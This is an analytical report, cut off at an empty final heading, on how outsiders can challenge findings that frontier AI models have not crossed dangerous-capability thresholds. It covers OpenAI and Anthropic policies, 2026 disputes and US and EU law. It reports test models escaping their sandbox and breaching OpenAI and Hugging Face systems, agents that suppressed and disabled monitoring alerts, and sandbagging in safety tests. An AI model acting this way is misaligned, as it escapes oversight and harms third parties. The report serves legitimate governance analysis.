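# Challenging a finding that an AI capability trigger was not met

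## What a finding that a trigger was not met says, and how it can be wrong

A capability trigger is a stated level of dangerous AI capability that, once a model reaches it, requires stronger safeguards or a halt to the model's training, release, or both. For example, a trigger might be the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Some proposed agreements would rely on such triggers. AI developers wrote most of the triggers in use today into their own safety policies, usually calling them "capability thresholds".

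A negative finding is an official or company decision that a model has not reached the trigger, after which the model goes ahead. If the model has in fact reached the trigger, the finding is a false clearance. The opposite error, a false halt, stops a model that has not reached the trigger.

A developer whose model is wrongly halted notices at once and has every reason to complain, but one whose model is wrongly cleared is content. Anyone who contests a false clearance will therefore probably be an outsider, such as a foreign government, a campaign group or a scientist with contrary results. A reverse appeal is a challenge to a negative finding by someone who thinks the model should have been halted. Some legal systems don't allow reverse appeals because they grant one-way appeal rights, which let only the party refused or halted appeal.

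### Who makes the finding today

The 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine developers whose policies had capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and G42. Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy voluntary in announcing the latest rewrite. But lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have used such frameworks as a foundation for regulation, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The decision about a given model still starts inside the company, as the procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic show.

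OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two triggers, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. It says it will "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified what safeguards would suffice.

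Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a trigger. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. If the model stays below those scores, the group may make a negative finding, concluding that the model has neither High nor Critical capability, and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive" first, which might involve human experts trying to draw out the capability, laboratory studies, or an assessment by outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

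A negative finding under this procedure can affect more than the model OpenAI tested. When the company fine-tunes a model it has placed below High, or trains a smaller model from it, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless it has reason to believe that capability has jumped. An error about the original model can therefore carry over to models derived from it. The Safety Advisory Group also decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model at all, so a model can go untested on the judgement of the same people who would have reviewed its results. Some of this may change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that a new version of the framework was on the way.

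Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by contrast sets out triggers but no fixed list of tests in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a trigger has been met. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report discussing whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

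Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the trigger for automated AI research. A finding that the model has not crossed that trigger therefore removes the duty to have an outsider check the report, even if the finding is wrong. The trust can still request a review, and Anthropic says it is working towards regular ones, but reviewers only publish comments and the company makes the decision. Anthropic recommends to the industry and governments that third parties ultimately judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, but its own policy does not set this up.

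A finding that a trigger was met does not necessarily bring a halt either. GovAI recalls that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since the February 2026 rewrite, the firm commitment to delay has been narrower. It applies, for example, where Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, accompanied by its *Safety overview* (2026), even though it had by then placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded to the trigger by strengthening safeguards rather than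 withholding the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) suggests that outsiders can't hold a company to much on texts like these. It scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the policy relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The reviewers found the commitments vague enough that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The scores assess the documents rather than the companies' conduct, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite, so they do not show that any particular finding was wrong. They do suggest that proving one wrong would be difficult, because a challenger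 needs a measurable condition to check it against.

### "Not shown" and "absent"

A capability test records what a model did under certain conditions. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the capability, but a failure has at least two possible explanations. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may have an ability that the testers failed to draw out. Evaluators call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". It includes giving the model good tools, letting it try several times, and removing its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests.

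OpenAI tries to test models under conditions that bring out their full capability, using the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, it treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. The automated tests also rely on proxy tasks, because it would be dangerous to have a model help build a biological weapon as a test. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI lists this as a research problem, to which the response would be better elicitation or a deliberately cautious estimate of the true capability.

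Weak elicitation has happened in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques (taking the best of several answers, or having the model reason in steps before answering). The company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) records this, along with its judgement that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. That judgement may well have been right, but Anthropic was assessing the weakness of its own tests.

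An "inability argument", as Stelling and colleagues explain, is the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability. Other safety arguments rest on safeguards that would contain a capable model, or on evidence that the model would not attempt harm. A finding that a trigger was not met relies only on inability, so if the model does have the capability, the finding gives no other reason to think the model is safe.

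Showing that a trigger was not met gets harder as models approach it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a trigger then in its policy for the automation of AI research. It conceded that confidently ruling the trigger out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like, so it also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, let the company clear a model for its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the triggers. A finding in those terms means that the model is short of the triggers by some margin, whereas a finding only that it "has not crossed" a trigger could still be true if one small improvement would take it across.

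An evaluation may also be unable to determine whether a trigger was met. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in Astra. It paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. An agreement that recognises only "met" and "not met" would need a rule for this case. If the regulator must prove that a model has crossed the threshold before it can order a halt, an inconclusive result has the same effect as a finding that the trigger was not met.

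### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a regulator tests 1,000 models and that 20% of them are over the line. The tests detect 80% of those, and they wrongly flag 5% of the rest. The regulator halts every model that the tests flag and clears all the others. (All these figures are made up.)

| | Cleared | Halted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the line | 40 false clearances | 160 | 200 |
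| Not over the line | 760 | 40 false halts | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 cleared models, 40 are over the line, which is 5%. In general, if p is the share of models over the line, d the share of those that the tests detect, and f the share of the rest that they wrongly flag, then the share of cleared models that are over the line is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

and here that gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76) = 0.05.

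The negative finding therefore cuts the chance that a model is over the line from 20% to 5%. That 5% depends both on the tests and on the share of all models that are over the line. If that share were half instead of a fifth, about 17% of the models cleared by the same tests would be over the line. This is roughly what one should expect as models in general become more capable, so a testing regime with a good record can produce less and less reliable clearances even if the testers work as well as before. Poorer elicitation also makes clearances less reliable. With the original 20%, tests that detect only half of the dangerous models leave nearly 12% of the cleared ones over the line.

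The example contains 40 false halts and 40 false clearances, but under one-way appeal rights only the false halts could reach a reviewer. Real regulators would not have the table, because measuring d requires knowing which models are truly over the threshold. If evaluators had a dependable way to know that, they would use it instead of the tests.

### Grounds for a reverse appeal

A challenger could argue that the tests were inadequate. The evaluators may have allowed too few attempts, withheld tools that a real attacker would have, or chosen proxy tasks that are weak evidence of ability on the dangerous task. But to argue this, the challenger has to know how the evaluators ran the tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that the precise conditions of an evaluation are rarely public, and that the people who bear the risks of these systems can do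 little to scrutinise or contest them. They propose independent auditors with secure access to confidential material, because they think companies should not be "checking their own homework". Such an auditor could supply the evidence needed for a reverse appeal on this ground.

A challenger could also accept every test result and argue that the decision-maker misread the trigger's wording. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy tied one trigger to AI compressing two years of progress into one. After publication, readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or only doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the former. Researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily advance the field twice as fast, so a model that only doubled their productivity would have met the trigger on the second reading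 but not on the first. OpenAI's Critical trigger for cybersecurity refers to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", where the meanings of "many" and "hardened" are open to dispute. Disputes about wording require less confidential material than disputes about testing, though the challenger must still know what the model did.

The remaining ground for a challenge is new evidence. The original finding may have been reasonable when it was made, but then someone discovers a better way of prompting the model or connects it to new tools, or an incident reveals an ability that no test had looked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports such a revision, in which further evaluations changed the company's earlier "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra met the Critical trigger. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become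 misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to include their assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. If findings do not lapse automatically, late challenges have to be possible, because a short deadline for appeals would exclude the evidence most likely to matter.

### Standing, standard of review and remittal

Even a sound objection fails if the objector lacks standing, the legal right to bring that challenge. Courts and statutes often reserve standing for people whom the decision affects directly, which is a problem when the danger is spread across everyone.

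The standard of review is how closely a reviewing body examines the first decision, from checking its reasons to deciding the question afresh. Under the lightest standard, a false clearance can survive if the decision-maker followed the steps and explained the decision intelligibly. The third-party review that Anthropic commissions about once a year is lighter still, because it checks only whether the policy's procedures were followed, not whether the outcomes were right.

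Remittal sends a decision back to the body that made it, which must then decide again. That body may run better tests and reach the same answer, so a challenger can win a reverse appeal without stopping the model. Unless the reviewer also suspends the clearance, the developer can keep training or selling the model while the body reconsiders.

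## OpenAI's threshold decisions and the groups that disputed them, 2026

Outside groups twice accused OpenAI in 2026 of applying its own triggers too leniently. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argued that a new coding model needed safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. In July, after OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, several policy groups argued that at least one of those models had reached the Critical trigger for cybersecurity. Both challenges were in substance reverse appeals. No official body had a procedure for hearing them, so the critics had to use the press and social media.

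### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High trigger

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High in this area if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems that are fairly well secured, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

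OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex met either criterion for a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three tests. They measure whether a model can solve professional-level hacking puzzles, how consistently it can break into flawed web applications, and whether it can attack simulated networks from start to finish. No earlier model had reached the scores that OpenAI required on all three. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of the 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On the consistency test, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, so the three-point gain may have changed the classification.

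OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones. The security company Irregular also tested the model and found that it solved none of the challenges in one set of multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI still treated the model as having High capability because it could not rule this out.

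Under OpenAI's framework, that decision requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had deployed the model without the misalignment safeguards.

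OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only to a model that also has long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that expert judgement, including the Safety Advisory Group's, confirmed this. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions.

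| | Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's reading, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When misalignment safeguards apply | To a model with High cyber capability, "for large-scale internal deployment" | Only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Where autonomy comes in | In the description of the risk, and among the arguments for why safeguards are sufficient | As a condition for needing the safeguards at all |
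| Evidence about autonomy | "Long-range Autonomy capability evaluations" | No robust evaluations yet, so proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of computer tasks |

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column of OpenAI's framework that explains the risk, where OpenAI warns that a model able to evade its monitoring could, if it also had long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The neighbouring column, which lists the safeguards, does not mention autonomy as a condition. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, since a safeguard against a danger that arises only with autonomy might seem pointless for a model that lacks it.

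An appendix to the framework makes that reading harder to accept. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. Low autonomy therefore helps to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI would have to support the claim with test results in a report to the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's reading, no such report is necessary. The company would have struggled to write a good one because it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that its monitoring, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for one.

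Another entry in the framework could support either side. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists, as a possible response, requiring a misalignment report for any model with High or Critical capability in any area. Read alone, this entry covers GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI could say that it applies only to models with long-range autonomy, because it is listed as a response to that capability.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Her article presents the Midas Project's side, but that side's reading fits the text better than OpenAI's.

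The Midas Project also disputed the facts, arguing that OpenAI could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, given that a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. Some evidence in the system card supports this argument. OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on inability.

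None of this evidence shows long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it. Apollo's tasks were short, and Apollo had explicitly told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo otherwise found little covert deception. A model that works for a long time on a problem set by experts may still be unable to run a whole attack without direction. The evidence is inconclusive, and the Midas Project's better argument was that OpenAI had no adequate way to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy.

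Within OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review such decisions, the board can reverse them, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. But the chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the Safety Advisory Group. Outside groups have no right to bring objections to any of them, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

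### The Hugging Face breach and the Critical trigger

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack either company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model called Internal Model 1. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model that played a smaller part in the breach.

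Four days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, Nolan published a second article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026). Calvin told her that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

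OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability has two parts, and a model needs to satisfy only one of them:

- **The zero-day test.** Without human intervention, the model can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
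- **The novel-attack test.** Starting from no more than a "high level desired goal", the model can plan "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish.

The incident meets some of the zero-day test's requirements. The models found and exploited several unknown flaws without human guidance. It is less clear that they did so in "many" systems, or that a hosting service for AI models counts as a "critical" one. Johnston himself raised the problem of "all severity levels", suggesting that the test might require a more serious exploit than the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

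The phrase could mean that a model must be able to produce exploits at every severity level, or that exploits of any severity count. Even on the first, stricter reading, the breach would not show that the models fell short, because they used only the exploits that served their purpose and might have been able to produce more severe ones. But the critics were claiming that a model had met the definition, and on the stricter reading they did not have enough evidence from the zero-day test.

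The novel-attack test suits their argument better because it has no severity requirement. Nobody gave the models a plan for the attack. Whether the attack was "novel" is debatable, but OpenAI's framework lists the use of new zero-day flaws as an example of a novel operation, and the models did use such flaws. Their argument is weaker on whether the targets were "hardened". The models defeated the controls OpenAI had built to isolate its tests. But their route into Hugging Face also relied on login credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, which presumably would not have happened with a well-secured target.

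The framework also doesn't address whether a trigger that refers to what "a model" can do covers many copies working together. Many copies of the model took part, sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, and OpenAI wrote that this pooling amplified their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". The use of many copies would be a poor reason for a negative finding, since an attacker with access to the model could run many copies too.

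So the critics had a reasonable case on the novel-attack test but a doubtful one on the zero-day test. They were working from public accounts of the incident, a month before OpenAI's detailed findings came out. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentator had called the 2025 framework's High trigger for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". The July dispute suggests that the Critical trigger is also rather vague.

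### What OpenAI decided, and about which model

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It also said it had assessed previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High rather than Critical. OpenAI had therefore found that GPT‑5.6‑Sol, one of the two models in the July breach, did not meet the Critical trigger. It gave no reasons for this finding that addressed the critics' argument, and did not say whether it had reviewed the finding after the breach.

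Internal Model 1 is harder to classify. The August announcement does not name it, and the phrase "previous models" may or may not include it. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that Internal Model 1 never received that designation. OpenAI may have rated it High or not rated it at all. OpenAI reported that by then it had quarantined the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI had since deactivated the model.

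The framework may not have required OpenAI to rate Internal Model 1. OpenAI applies it to models that it plans to release and to internal systems that represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI never intended to release Internal Model 1, which was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and so might not have looked like a substantial increase. OpenAI can also choose to assess a model during development if it foresees a severe risk, but that too is the company's own judgement. If nobody rated the model, the July critics had no negative finding to challenge, and a right to contest only formal findings would not have helped them. Under such a right, a developer could avoid a challenge by not making a finding.

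Astra's designation does not prove that the July critics were right. OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the breach, and it based the designation on separate tests. In those tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, one of which gave it full control of the operating system. Internal Model 1 might or might not have been able to do the same.

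The designation gives critics some evidence of how OpenAI applies the trigger. The company summarised the trigger as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This resembles the zero-day test, but omits "all severity levels" and the requirement that the systems be "critical". OpenAI quoted the full definition further down and did not specify which of the two tests Astra had met. If OpenAI applies the looser summary in practice, Johnston's doubt about severity matters less than he feared.

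The breach also revived the February dispute. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI had exempted GPT-5.3-Codex from the misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face had operated on their own for days. The breach is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a different model. But GPT-5.6 Sol was High in cybersecurity, so if it also had long-range autonomy, the safeguards would apply to it even on OpenAI's narrower reading. OpenAI could still object that Internal Model 1 carried out most of the breach, or that running a test is not "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards during the test to measure their capabilities. It later reported that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach.

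### "Cannot rule out" as a rule of decision

OpenAI used two opposite rules for GPT-5.3-Codex. The evidence on cyber capability was inconclusive, and the company assumed that the model had reached the trigger. The evidence on long-range autonomy was also inconclusive, and there it assumed that the model lacked the ability. (On a third question, whether the model was High in speeding up AI research, OpenAI concluded that its tests did rule this out.)

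The choice of rule determines what a challenger has to prove. If safeguards apply unless the developer can rule out a dangerous capability, a challenger needs only to find a serious gap in the evidence, such as the missing tests for autonomy. If safeguards apply only after someone has demonstrated the capability, the challenger must demonstrate it, usually without access to the model. If OpenAI had applied the first, more cautious rule to autonomy, the Midas Project would probably have been right about the safeguards even on the company's reading of the text. The July critics would also have had a strong case, because it is hard to see how anyone could have ruled out Critical capability in Internal Model 1 soon after the breach.

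However, the framework does not require OpenAI to treat an inconclusive result as a positive one. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to add safeguards during development for models it forecasts will become Critical, but neither promise imposes that rule. OpenAI was therefore more careful than the framework required when it treated an inconclusive result as positive for GPT-5.3-Codex, and an outsider would have had no grounds under the framework to complain if it had not.

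The rule also had weaker effects at the higher trigger. In February, OpenAI could not rule out a High rating, so it applied the misuse safeguards that go with one. In August, it could not rule out a Critical rating but paused only part of its work on Astra. A company may be more willing to assume that a model has a dangerous capability when doing so requires extra monitoring than when it requires halting work.

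Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing some thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is evidence that a company is under pressure to find that a trigger was not met when meeting it would hurt its business, but it doesn't show that OpenAI gave in to such pressure in either dispute.

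### Who can enforce the state laws

Both disputes concerned a safety framework that OpenAI wrote for itself, but California law now makes such frameworks partly enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Since January 2026, the act has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has banned misleading statements about whether they do. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken this law with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied.

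Only California's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A group like the Midas Project can send him evidence, but SB 53 gives it no way to make him investigate, reach a decision or explain why he has not. When Nolan asked about the Midas Project's February complaint, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

If the Attorney General sued over a threshold decision, a court would have to interpret the developer's own words, which gives developers a reason to write less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic kept its detailed policy voluntary and, to comply with SB 53, published a separate, less detailed document that has risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A challenger who proved that an Anthropic model had crossed a trigger in the detailed policy might therefore be unable to show a breach of SB 53.

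New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, so the same group could not use it to sue either.

In response to the July breach, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, and invites anyone with information to come forward. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) had reported Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

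California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants court orders against the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

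The investigation has already produced information that campaign groups could not have obtained alone. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint cites more than 80 cases in which agents under test escaped OpenAI's control, all of which the company disclosed to the Attorney General. But his office told the Los Angeles Times that the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

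The suit does not challenge OpenAI's classification of its models. The accounts by the Los Angeles Times, CBS News and the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mention neither a claim under SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. The closest link to the February dispute is an allegation, described by the Associated Press, that OpenAI had discovered that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's framework are meant to prevent such behaviour. A judge could find that OpenAI's testing was unsafe and order changes to it without deciding whether Internal Model 1 was Critical.

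Private parties can also use the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. Hugging Face might qualify if the breach cost it money. A campaign group that objects to a threshold decision before anything has gone wrong would usually have lost nothing, so it could not sue under this law.

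## Who may contest a model's classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its own threshold for classifying a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", whereas the Californian and New York laws hold developers to thresholds the developers wrote themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides disputed cases. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. The Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

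Classification as a model with systemic risk requires the provider (the Act's word for the developer) to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. It does not stop the model's training or release. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market under Article 93, but that is a separate decision. Systemic-risk status therefore works as a capability trigger for stronger safeguards, and a decision that a model lacks this status is a negative finding.

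### How a model comes to be classified

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Lawmakers expected providers to know early because training requires them to allocate computing power in advance (Recital 112).

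Article 52 allows a provider to argue, when it notifies the Commission of a model, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company might have trained a large model so inefficiently that it is far less capable than the leading models. The Commission must reject arguments that the provider can't substantiate, so an inconclusive case counts against the provider. OpenAI voluntarily adopted a similar rule for GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability, whereas the Act's rule is mandatory.

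The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
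- reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

Most of the criteria for designating a model measure its size or reach rather than its dangerous capabilities. The burden of proof is also reversed, because the Commission has to make the case for designation, and the model stays unclassified if the result is inconclusive.

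A model below the compute threshold can go unclassified without the Commission making a decision. Its provider must still notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, but a provider that believes it has none will not do so. The Act also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which the company never meant to release, would probably have fallen outside the Act for that reason.

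### Providers, the scientific panel and downstream companies

Providers have the broadest rights to contest a classification. Once the Commission has designated a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. It can ask again six months after each refusal. This right covers only designated models, so a provider that tried and failed to rebut the compute presumption can't use it, though it can sue. Article 52 doesn't give anyone the right to request reassessment of a model that the Commission has cleared, however strong the new evidence. The Commission could still reopen the question, since it can designate a model on its own initiative.

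The Act's closest equivalent to an appeal against a decision not to classify a model is the qualified alert. Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send a reasoned warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification. That is a low bar, and the article does not prevent an alert about a model whose provider has already persuaded the Commission not to classify it.

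Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative under Article 7 of the panel's rules, set out in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). But Article 18 requires a simple majority of members to issue one, which is 31 votes on the present panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to act. If the Office first asks for more evidence, as Article 19 permits, the two weeks start only when that evidence arrives. The Office can also close the alert without taking measures, and the rules give the panel no right of appeal.

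Designation after an alert is optional too, since the Commission "may" designate. (Article 52 mentions only alerts about concrete risks at this point, not alerts about classification. The omission hardly matters, because the Commission doesn't need an alert to designate.)

Downstream providers, typically companies that build products on another company's model, can lodge complaints about any "infringement of this Regulation", according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*. But the form that the Commission introduced in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the model providers' main duties.

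A downstream company could still use the complaint form to dispute a classification indirectly. If a provider has wrongly treated its model as free of systemic risk, it has probably neglected the extra duties in Article 55, which is an infringement. This argument fails once the Commission has accepted a rebuttal from the provider, because Article 55 then no longer applies to the model.

A campaign group might qualify as a downstream provider by releasing an application, even a free one, built on the model. The group would have to explain in its complaint why it qualified, and the AI Office might well regard the application as a pretext.

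### Campaign groups and governments

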